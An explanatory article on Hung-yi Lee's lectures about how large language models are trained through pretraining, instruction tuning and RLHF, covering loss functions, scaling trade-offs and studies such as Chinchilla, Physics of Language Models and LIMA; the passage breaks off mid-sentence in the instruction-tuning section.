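# Hung-yi Lee's "history of LLM training" lectures: pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF

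## Lee's lectures and the three stages in outline

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models, which the companies train in several rounds. Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), a professor at National Taiwan University in Taipei, explained those rounds in three Mandarin lectures in spring 2024, all titled 大型語言模型修練史, roughly "A history of the large language model's training". The model first learns from web text (pretraining), then from answers that people wrote (instruction tuning), and finally from people's judgements of its own answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

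### The course

Lee mostly researches speech and language processing. According to National Taiwan University's *Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅)* page, he earned his doctorate there in 2012 and spent most of a year at MIT before joining the university's faculty. Many people know him as a teacher, and his YouTube channel on deep learning has more than 350,000 subscribers, according to the university's *Principal Investigator* profile.

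In *生成式人工智慧導論* ("Introduction to Generative AI"), the plan for the 2024 course, Lee traces the course to a conversation after a machine-learning class in spring 2023. Someone asked how to make a machine sort articles into categories. Lee began with the textbook answer of collecting labelled articles and training a classifier on them. When he learned that the person needed the feature for a start-up, he told them to forget all that and use ChatGPT.

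The course was for people who had already used tools like ChatGPT and wanted to know the principles behind them. Lee required no earlier AI course, specialised mathematics or programming. NTU Highlights' *Unveiling Generative AI* reports that students came from electrical engineering, computer science and the liberal arts, and that several liberal arts departments made the course an elective or a requirement. So Lee deliberately simplifies a good deal. He also tells students who want more to read the papers cited on his slides, which makes many of his claims easy to check.

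The course website lists the slides for the second stage under 22 March 2024 and those for the third under 12 April. Lee's February plan had other subjects on both dates (deep learning and the Transformer, then evaluation and ethics), so he seems to have rearranged the middle of the term. The lectures are still close to the matching homework in that plan. Students were to start training their own language model on 29 March, and an assignment on learning from human feedback was scheduled for 12 April.

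The "history" (史) in the title is that of one model going through successive rounds of training, not a year-by-year account of the field. The word 修練 suggests the disciplined training of a martial artist, and the subtitles of the three lectures continue the comparison, with the pupil practising alone, then getting pointers from a master, and then going into real combat. The second-stage slides have a plainer heading, *大型語言模型的成長史* ("The growth history of large language models").

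Lee has since revised the material more than once. *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限* ("The power and limits of the pretrain–alignment paradigm") covers the same three stages for a machine-learning class. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) page dates that lecture to 28 March 2025. A fuller reworking followed in November 2025. In National Taiwan University's autumn 2025 course plan, Lee's team still recommends the 2024 recordings as preparation.

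### One token at a time

Lee's recurring example is the question "What is Taiwan's highest mountain?" The answer is Yushan (玉山, "Jade Mountain"), which is two characters in Chinese. A language model produces them one at a time. It treats the question as unfinished text and outputs 玉. The program adds 玉 to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, and the model outputs 山. Once the text includes 玉山, the model outputs an end token, a special symbol marking the answer as complete, and the process stops.

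In *什麼是生成式人工智慧？* ("What is generative AI?"), the opening lecture of February 2024, Lee calls this 文字接龍, after a word-chain game. The usual English term is next-token prediction. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. In the mountain example, each token is one Chinese character, but a token can also be a word or part of a word.

Lee uses a calculation to explain why an answer is broken up like this. If Chinese had only 1,000 common characters, there would be 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible 100-character essays, compared with an estimated total of roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. No program can compare that many essays and pick the best. Picking the next character from a list of 1,000 is much easier. It is a classification problem, like deciding whether an email is spam, but with more categories.

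Strictly, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lee's September 2025 lecture *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* ("The principles of generative AI in one lesson") illustrates this with the unfinished word 人工 ("artificial"). The next token might be 智, which begins the word for "intelligence", with probability 0.5, or 呼, which begins the word for "respiration", with probability 0.2. Because the draw is random, the same question can get differently worded answers. An answer about the mountain may open with 玉, with 是 ("is") or with 答 (the start of "the answer is"), and all three openings can lead to Yushan. Lee reassures students that the model will not answer "sandwich" (三明治), because 三 has a very low probability after that question.

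### What training adjusts

A mathematical function produces the probabilities, and Lee explains how such a function is trained with a junior high school equation, y = ax + b. If x = 4 must give 5 and x = 2 must give −1, then a = 3 and b = −7. The numbers a and b are the parameters, and finding them from examples is training. Testing means applying the finished function to a new input, such as x = 1, which gives −4. A language model is also a function whose parameters are found from examples, but its input is an unfinished text, its output is a set of token probabilities, and it has hundreds of millions of parameters or many more. By September 2025 Lee was joking that models with ten billion parameters were everywhere.

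Nobody can solve for that many parameters by hand. Training instead starts from some set of values and improves them step by step, and for that it needs a measure of how wrong the current values are. This measure is the loss. For next-token prediction the standard choice is cross-entropy, which Lee, in *一堂課看懂訓練類神經網路的各種訣竅* ("Techniques for training neural networks in one lesson"), sets out in 2025. In slightly different notation from his:

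loss = −Σᵢ tᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. The model's probability for token i is pᵢ, and tᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Every term except one is therefore zero, and the formula shrinks to

loss = −ln p(correct token)

In an example from Lee's November 2025 slides, *大型語言模型的學習歷程* ("The learning process of large language models"), the model continues "Taiwan's highest mountain is" by giving 玉 a probability of 0.73, 大 ("big") 0.18 and 人 ("person") 0.09. The correct token is 玉, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the model had given 玉 only 0.09, the loss would have been about 2.41, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero.

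The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Suppose the model gives 玉 a probability of 0.73, then 山 0.95, then the end token 0.90 (the last two figures are invented for the example). The losses are about 0.31, 0.05 and 0.11, which add up to 0.47. This sum equals −ln(0.73 × 0.95 × 0.90), the negative log of the complete answer's probability, so lowering the token losses makes the complete answer more likely.

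Lee shows why counting right and wrong predictions does not work as a training loss. In his example, a classifier scores the wrong class at 2 and the right class at 1. If the right class's score rises by 0.01, the wrong class still wins, so the count stays the same and can't be used to tell which way to change the parameters. The softmax function turns the original scores into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which give a cross-entropy loss of 1.313. After the small rise, the loss falls to 1.306.

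Training uses these small differences through a procedure called gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Engineers choose it in advance, and a bad choice can make training fail. In one of Lee's demonstrations, a rate of 0.001 sends the parameters outside the plotted area by the second step, while at 0.0001 they do not reach the bottom of the valley in a hundred steps.

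### Overfitting and the starting point

A model can have a low loss on its training data and still answer new questions badly. A student's notes on the course, *生成式人工智慧課導論學習筆記* (2024), record the example from the first lecture, a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If the classifier relies on a feature such as colour, it can overfit, meaning that it does well on the training pictures but fails on others. Engineers detect overfitting by holding some data back from training and measuring the loss on that data, called the validation loss. A low training loss with a high validation loss suggests overfitting.

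Lee's second-stage slides include a version for language models. In it, a model has learned only from a handful of human-written answers, one of them about Taiwan's highest mountain. The rule "if the question contains 最 ('most'), answer Yushan" fits this example perfectly, and nothing in the training data contradicts it. A model that follows this rule also answers Yushan when asked for the deepest ocean trench in the world (世界最深的海溝).

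More data helps training find a sensible rule rather than a foolish one, and so does a good initialisation, the set of parameter values from which a round of training begins. Lee pictures the loss as a landscape with several valleys that may be equally deep. Gradient descent moves downhill into one of them, and the starting point largely determines which. Two valleys with the same training loss can still lead to different results on new data, and Lee contrasts a flat basin with a narrow canyon. The usual reasoning is that new data shifts the landscape slightly, which changes the loss little in a flat basin but a lot in a narrow canyon.

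Most of the techniques on Lee's 2025 list help either to lower the training loss or to improve results on new data. He says good initialisation does both, and gives pretraining as his example. The idea of pretraining as good initialisation connects the three lectures.

### Three stages of one model

Pretraining starts from random parameters, according to another student's English notes, *genai course notes*. Instruction tuning starts from the parameters that pretraining produced, and RLHF starts from those that instruction tuning produced. Instruction tuning can work with comparatively few examples because it modifies a model that has already been trained.

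| Stage | Data | Who supplies the answer | Type of learning | Lee's slogan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Large amounts of text, mostly from the web | Nobody in particular: the next token is already in the text | Self-supervised | 自我學習，累積實力 ("Study alone, build up strength") |
| Instruction tuning | Requests with model answers | People write the answers | Supervised | 名師指點，發揮潛力 ("Pointers from a master bring out potential") |
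| RLHF | The model's own answers, with people's judgements | The model writes the answers and people judge them | Reinforcement | 參與實戰，打磨技巧 ("Enter real combat, polish technique") |

Lee illustrates each row with a tiny training example. For pretraining, the text 人工智 should lead to 慧, which completes "artificial intelligence". For instruction tuning, the question "Who are you?" should lead to 我 ("I"), the first token of the answer a person wrote. The RLHF example gives two complete answers to the mountain question, "Yushan" and "Who can tell me?", and indicates that people prefer the first, instead of specifying a single correct token.

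In November 2025 Lee replaced the martial artist with a child. Pretraining became the years before school (學齡前), supervised fine-tuning, his newer name for instruction tuning, became going to school (上學校), and RLHF became going out into society (出社會). I think the new comparison better captures the difference between the last two stages. A teacher supplies the correct answer at school, while an adult at work often learns only whether other people were satisfied. In Lee's slides, people likewise give standard answers during supervised fine-tuning and only feedback during RLHF. The comparison fits pretraining less well, since no preschool child reads the trillions of tokens that a model does.

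The same slides have the heading "Every stage is learning next-token prediction" (每一個階段都在學文字接龍). This correctly describes what the model does, since it produces one token after another at every stage, and the network design and optimisation method can stay the same throughout. It describes the loss less exactly, because the formula −ln p(correct token) applies only to pretraining and instruction tuning, where a correct next token exists. In RLHF, the training signal is a score for a complete answer, and this score usually comes from a second model that imitates human judges. Lee makes this distinction later in the same lecture.

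Lee groups instruction tuning and RLHF together as alignment. On his slides, pretraining makes the model familiar with human language, and alignment teaches it how it should respond. This is narrower than the meaning common in AI safety research, where alignment is the general problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Lee uses the word for the two training stages, whether or not they make the model act that way.

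A released model that has only been pretrained is called a base or foundation model, and one that has also been aligned is called a chat or instruct model. In a follow-up lecture from late 2025, *通用模型的終身學習* ("Lifelong learning for general-purpose models"), Lee adds that other developers train the finished model further, for instance to add new knowledge or a new skill.

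## The first stage: pretraining on web text

### Training pairs without labels

Lee's example sentence for the first stage is 人工智慧真神奇! ("Artificial intelligence is amazing!"). If each character and the exclamation mark count as one token, a program can cut the sentence in seven places. Each cut gives an unfinished text and the token that should follow it:

| Unfinished text | Correct next token |
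| --- | --- |
| 人 | 工 |
| 人工 | 智 |
| 人工智 | 慧 |
| 人工智慧 | 真 |
| 人工智慧真 | 神 |
| 人工智慧真神 | 奇 |
| 人工智慧真神奇 | ! |

Lee shows the first four pairs on his November 2025 slides, and the rest follow the same pattern. A web page of 1,000 tokens gives 999 pairs, and nobody has to write the answers.

In earlier slides from 2023, *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術* ("The key technology behind ChatGPT"), Lee compares this with ordinary supervised learning. To train a translation program with supervised learning, people first have to collect English sentences with their Chinese translations, such as "I eat an apple" with 我吃蘋果. In next-token prediction, the answers come from the text itself, so researchers call it self-supervised learning (自督導式學習). People still choose and clean the text, and Lee says only that they intervene very little (人工介入很少).

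Pretraining does not check whether a text is true. One of Lee's 2023 examples continues "The world's highest peak is" with 喜馬拉雅山 (the Himalayas), which is a mountain range. His 2024 slides on the second stage give the answer as 聖母峰 (Mount Everest). A model would learn from either version, because a token counts as correct if it came next in the text.

### Knowledge of language and knowledge of the world

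Lee says a model needs two kinds of knowledge to continue a text well. The first is knowledge of language. After 這個人突然就 ("this person suddenly"), the next word can be 跑 ("runs") or 飛 ("flies"), but the particle 的 would be ungrammatical. The second is knowledge of the world. "Water boils at" should lead to 100 degrees Celsius, but after a mention of low pressure, 50 degrees may be right. (Water boils at 50 °C at about an eighth of atmospheric pressure.) A model that has learned only the usual figure will get the low-pressure case wrong, and there are many such conditions to learn.

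To show how much text this takes, Lee cites *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), which compares English models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. All are versions of RoBERTa, a model that is also self-supervised but learns by filling in hidden words instead of continuing a text.

One test used pairs of sentences that differed by a single edit, only one of which was grammatical. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and more data added only another 6 points. In another test, the researchers trained small classifiers to recover features such as parts of speech from the models' internal values. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words were enough for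 90% of the possible improvement.

Models needed much more text to learn common sense. On a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. The researchers also tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks. Scores on most of these rose fastest after 1 billion words, and scores on nearly all of them were still rising at 30 billion.

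This fits Lee's distinction, but the study measured world knowledge only roughly. It did not test recall of facts such as boiling points, and the pronoun results were noisy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model may encode the information a task needs without being able to use it. They mention a conflicting result, in which models trained many times over on about 500 million words did about as well on similar tasks as models given 34 billion.

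The grammar result makes Lee's comparison of pretraining with early childhood seem more apt than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining would suggest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a human learner takes in around 10 million to 100 million words, and their models learned most of their grammar from about the same amount.

### How much text, and which text

OpenAI's early GPT models grew quickly, as Lee's 2023 figures show:

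| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 1 GB |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |

Lee compares GPT-3's training to reading the complete Harry Potter novels 300,000 times. The training text took up 45 terabytes before filtering, and OpenAI kept a little over 1% of it.

By 2025 Lee was using 15 trillion tokens as his example of current pretraining scale, citing DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is 15 billion pages. Stacked at 100 sheets per centimeter, they would reach 1,500 km. A person who read a page every ten seconds without a break would need about 4,756 years. Lee compares this with the time since the Shang dynasty began, about 3,600 years ago.

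A model cannot store all of this word for word. Lee points students to a public web dataset of 15 trillion tokens that fills 44 terabytes. The smallest version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters, which take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the text is more than 2,700 times the size of the model. Lee describes this as "not rote memorisation, but compression" (不是死背，而是壓縮). Models still memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the data.

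That is one reason to delete duplicates. *2024 Hung-yi Lee*, a student's notes on the 2024 lecture, lists this cleaning step along with filtering out harmful content, removing special symbols and classifying text by quality. Lee's 2025 slides add a newer method, in which a language model rewrites web pages before another model trains on them.

Cleaning matters more because later stages may not undo what pretraining has done. In *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限*, Lee warns that once a model has seen something it should not have, developers can hardly remove it completely. He also advises against repeating the same text, and recommends using as much different text as possible for a given model and amount of computing.

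### Model size against data

Every extra token of training text takes computation, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train on more text only by making the model smaller. Lee compares this to choosing between a student who has read more textbooks and one with more natural talent.

A common estimate for the computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Doubling the model's size therefore costs as much as doubling the text.

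Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to the survey *EfficientLLM* (2025), or about one token per parameter. With the same computing budget, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

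Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C ≈ 120N², so the best model size is

N ≈ √(C/120)

Four times the computation should therefore go into a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text.

Recent open models often far exceed this ratio. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. The largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its ratio is about 22 if all parameters are counted and about 400 if only the active ones are.

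Hoffmann and colleagues could still be right. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, explains that their rule gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the computation needed to use the model afterwards. For the computation used to train the small Llama 3, the rule would recommend about 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion training tokens. That model would probably be better, but it would need nearly ten times as much computation to produce each token, so a company that expects millions of users may prefer the smaller one.

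### Uncut jade

Even after pretraining, a base model can be a poor assistant. Lee lists several ways it might continue the question "What is Taiwan's highest mountain?" It may answer Yushan and stop, but it may also continue with "Who can tell me?", "And which is the second highest?" or "I don't know either", or offer a choice between (A) Xueshan and (B) Alishan.

All of these are reasonable continuations of web text. The question could come from a multiple-choice exam or a forum post, where the next line is often another question. Lee explains that web data never taught the model to answer properly.

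The wording of the input therefore matters a lot. In Lee's 2024 example, the pretrained model continues the statement "Taiwan's highest mountain is" with Yushan, but when asked which mountain is the highest, it responds "Take a guess" (你猜猜看). Users of early GPT models learned to write inputs whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. Lee shows that GPT-2 could produce a summary when a long article was followed by "TL;DR", which people online write before a short version.

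Lee also gives an example from Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. The 7-billion-parameter base version answers "What is Machine Learning?" with a two-sentence definition and then repeats it. The chat version of the same model gives a definition and then explains how the algorithms learn.

According to the student's notes, Lee said that output quality improved very little from GPT-1 to GPT-3. This seems too harsh a judgement of the models' abilities, since Lee wrote in his 2023 slides that GPT-3 could sometimes write programs from instructions. It is fairer as a comment on how well the models answered ordinary questions.

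Lee calls the pretrained model uncut jade (璞玉), which still needs careful carving. The right answer is already among the model's likely outputs, and the later stages make the model choose it more often. The comparison fits the mountain question well, but it depends on pretraining having left the knowledge in a form that later training can use. Two experiments Lee cites test what pretraining contributes.

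### Learning a task in English and doing it in Chinese

The first experiment comes from Lee's own group. In *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Hsu, Liu and Lee (2019) had models mark the words in a passage that answered a question. The main model was a version of Google's BERT pretrained on 104 languages. Like RoBERTa, BERT learns by filling in hidden words.

The researchers tuned models on English or Chinese questions and tested them on Chinese ones. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the correct one, while F1 also gives credit for partial overlap.

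| Model | Pretraining text | Language of tuning questions | Exact match | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QANet | None | Chinese | 66.1 | 78.1 |
| English BERT | English | Chinese | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 104 languages | English | 63.3 | 78.8 |
| Multilingual BERT | 104 languages | Chinese | 81.2 | 88.7 |
| Multilingual BERT | 104 languages | English and Chinese | 82.6 | 90.1 |

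Human readers score 93.3 on F1. Multilingual BERT reached 78.8 without seeing any Chinese examples of the task, slightly above QANet, which had trained on Chinese questions. QANet has a different design, so the gap between the two does not measure the effect of pretraining alone. QANet had the higher exact-match score, though. BERT often found roughly the right place in the passage but marked too many or too few words.

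English BERT with added Chinese word vectors is a better comparison, because it had the same basic design as the multilingual model but was pretrained on English text. After tuning on the same Chinese questions, it scored almost 12 F1 points lower.

Word matching alone could not explain the English-tuned model's result. Looking for words that appear in both the question and the passage would work in any language, so Hsu and colleagues replaced every Chinese word with another Chinese word, creating an artificial language that no model had seen in pretraining. The model's F1 score fell from 78.8 to 17.5.

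Lee tells students that after multilingual pretraining, a model taught a task in one language automatically learns it in the others, but the results are uneven. A model tuned on Chinese questions scored an F1 of only 53.8 on an English test, compared with 88.6 after tuning on English. The Chinese training set was smaller, which may explain some of the gap.

### Why a fact needs several wordings

The second experiment gives a reason for using so much text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One was Anya Briar Forger, born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Because the people were invented, the researchers could control exactly what a model had read, which is impossible with web data.

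They pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, then tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half. The pretraining data included those people's biographies, but the tuning data had no questions about them.

The model got only 9.7% of the answers right when it was trained on one biography per person, although it had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Lee rounds this to 0%. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

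To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li examined what information the model's internal values contained at each point in a biography. When the training data had only one version of each person's biography, a simple classifier could hardly predict the employer from the values just after the name, and succeeded only at the word before the employer. The model had apparently learned the facts as a chain, in which the name, birth date, city, university and subject together led to the employer, Meta. A question supplies only the name, so the rest of the chain is missing.

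With five shuffled versions, the facts that came before the employer varied, so only the name was a reliable clue to the employer. The model then linked each fact directly to the name, and the classifier could predict nearly all the facts as soon as the name appeared. Changing only the wording raised accuracy to 41%, while putting the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%.

Lee retells the experiment with characters from the anime *BanG Dream! It's MyGO!!!!!*. A model learns that 高松燈 (Tomori Takamatsu) attends a certain school, belongs to the astronomy club and sings in the band. The example explains the chain clearly, but Lee's question, "Who is MyGO!!!!!'s vocalist?", goes from the fact to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's questions went from the name to the fact, so their 96.6% result is not evidence that a model could answer Lee's question.

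However, a model doesn't need to see every fact in several wordings. When the researchers rewrote the biographies of only some people, accuracy also improved for the others, to about 80% according to Lee. He attributes this to the model learning from the rewritten examples how to read a biography. This may help models use facts about obscure people, who are often described only once on the web.

The experiment also shows a limit of the jade comparison, because no tuning method the researchers tried could reliably recover facts stored in the wrong form. Mixing questions into pretraining worked much better, reaching 86.6% accuracy even with only one biography per person. Questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary web text, but Allen-Zhu and Li still advise developers to include more of them before pretraining ends.

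Many developers now do something similar in an extra phase, often called mid-training, between the main part of pretraining and instruction tuning. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, cleaner selection of text with more mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Lee doesn't list mid-training as a separate stage, but it would fit under pretraining because the task is the same.

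### Traces of next-token prediction

Lee has used several names for the habits that remain after pretraining: memories of a past life (前世) in 2023, after-effects (後遺症) in spring 2025, and relics (遺跡) in November 2025. His 2025 slides cite *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, as evidence. Autoregression means producing each token from the ones before it.

In one test, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Next-token prediction can explain the difference, since a model trained to produce likely text tends to replace an unlikely sentence with a more familiar one. The researchers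 also found it remarkable that a system trained to predict words could decode the cipher at all.

In 2024 McCoy's group repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but likely answers were still easier for it than unlikely ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than o1, so its results are a poor guide to the effect's size today. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem in this case by writing a short decoding program, which works equally well on any message.

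## The second stage: instruction tuning

### From answers to training pairs

Lee's second-stage slides give three examples of the answers that people write to train the base model. The model should answer Yushan when asked for Taiwan's highest mountain, say that it is an AI when asked who it is, and decline when asked how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. It therefore learns to refuse the same way it learns to answer other questions, by imitating what people wrote.

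A program turns each answer into next-token pairs, as in pretraining. The input starts with the label USER and the question about the mountain, followed by the label AI. The pairs are then:

| Text after the label AI | Correct next token |
| --- | --- |
| (nothing yet) | 玉 |
| 玉 | 山 |
| 玉山 | the end token |

The labels show the model whose words it is continuing. Without them, "What is Taiwan's highest mountain? Yushan" could be a question and its answer, or one person asking and then guessing. In the training data, the text after the label "AI" is always an answer.

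Developers often compute the loss on the answer alone, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did. For a question q and an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on,

loss = −Σₜ ln p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The question is part of the input but adds nothing to the sum, so the model learns to answer questions, not to write them.

### Why a few answers can be enough

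Human-written answers are expensive, so developers have few of them. Lee's central argument is that, even with so few examples, pretraining keeps the model from learning foolish rules such as answering "Yushan" whenever the question contains 最 ("most").

Web text is full of sentences with 最, and hardly any of them continue with Yushan, so a model that used the rule would have had a high loss in pretraining. The base model already correctly completes statements about the highest mountains in Taiwan and the world. It only has to learn to do the same after a question.

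Tuning starts from the pretrained parameters. The model could lower the loss by learning to answer Yushan whenever 最 appears, or only when the question is about Taiwan's highest mountain. The first rule would overwrite much of what the model has learned and move it far from its initial parameters, while the second needs a much smaller change. Gradient descent takes small steps, so a short round of tuning will probably end at the second rule. The tuned model can then answer Everest when asked about the world's highest mountain, although nobody taught it that answer during tuning. Lee's most dramatic example of this is the cross-lingual experiment, where training on English questions carried over to Chinese ones.

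This is an intuition about where training tends to end up, and Lee gives a counterexample. In *通用模型的終身學習*, he tunes OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the joke that the most handsome person in the world is Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅). The rule "after 誰是 ('who is'), write 李" fits this example as well as the intended rule. Lee uses this to explain that teaching a model one fact can spoil its answers to unrelated questions because the loss doesn't penalize changes to those answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes similar evidence from earlier research, in which the tokens of a newly learned answer became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

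One remedy is to add other questions to the training data, such as who the US president is. Another is to penalise movement away from the starting point:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + Σⱼ λⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here L is the ordinary loss, θⱼ is a parameter, and θⱼ⁰ is its value before tuning. The weight λⱼ is large for parameters that matter to the model's earlier abilities.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained parameters and trains only a small set of new ones, so the model can change in far fewer ways. The new parameters form pairs of narrow matrices, and the product of each pair is added to one of the original weight matrices.

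### Specialists and generalists

Lee describes two ways to turn a pretrained model into a useful one. The first is to train many specialist models, as developers did with the BERT family. A translation model learns from pairs such as "How are you?" and 你好嗎, while an editing model learns to correct "How is you?" Neither needs an instruction, because each performs only one task.

The second route produces one general-purpose model. The same pairs now need an instruction in front, such as "Please translate" or "Please correct the grammar". The developer has to collect examples of many tasks, but the model may then learn to follow instructions for tasks that were not in the data.

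Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this at Google with a 137-billion-parameter model. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and grouped the datasets into 12 types of task. To test the model on one type, they tuned it only on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples.

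The instructions themselves mattered, because models tuned on the same tasks without them did much worse on new types of task. Tuning also helped little when the task was already to finish a sentence or paragraph, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets. Both results fit Lee's argument, since a model that already continues text well has little to gain from an instruction to do so. However, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen types of task. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

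Instruction tuning took little computation compared with pretraining. FLAN was tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in its pretraining data. Google later tuned the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on more than 1,800 tasks. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that this used only 0.2% as much computation as pretraining.

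OpenAI took the generalist approach with different data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and from hired labellers, who wrote the answers. The finished model, InstructGPT, also went through RLHF. The researchers tuned another copy of GPT-3 on FLAN's data, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to that model's 78% of the time.

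That figure overstates the effect of the second-stage data, because only InstructGPT went through the third stage. A fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the written answers. The FLAN-tuned model won about 30% of those comparisons, so the written answers still had a clear advantage.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that academic datasets have less varied inputs than real users produce. The test requests came from the same service as the training requests, which helped InstructGPT, but they were real requests from OpenAI's customers.

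### Dotting the dragon's eyes

Lee sums up the second stage with the idiom 畫龍點睛, from a story in which painted dragons come to life once the artist dots in their eyes. In this analogy, pretraining is painting the dragon and instruction tuning is dotting in its eyes.

His main evidence is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an academic collection. The requests varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test requests, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

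Evaluators still preferred the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in the other 57% of comparisons. The more useful result for developers came from a smaller model, where varied requests and better answers helped but more examples of the same kind did not. LIMA was trained on only 13 examples involving harmful requests, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 test requests with malicious intent.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

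In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often openings and connecting words, such as "Thank" and "However", or words used in refusals. Key facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

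Llama 2's chat version had also been through RLHF, but the researchers found a similar pattern in two models that had only been through instruction tuning. They also got good answers from base models without tuning, by putting three carefully written examples and some general instructions in the input.

The percentages make the change look smaller than it is for users. At every position, the base model was given the start of the chat model's answer, and the biggest differences came early. Opening with "Sorry" instead of "Sure" can determine whether the user gets help, though the two models may agree on nearly every token after that. *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限* describes alignment as changing behaviour greatly on one slide and only a little on others. The first description is right about whole answers, and the second is right about individual tokens.

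### Teaching facts the model does not know

If tuning mostly brings out existing knowledge, it should be a poor way to add facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model each question many times, with different worked examples in the input, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

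The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes elsewhere. A simple equation described the results well:

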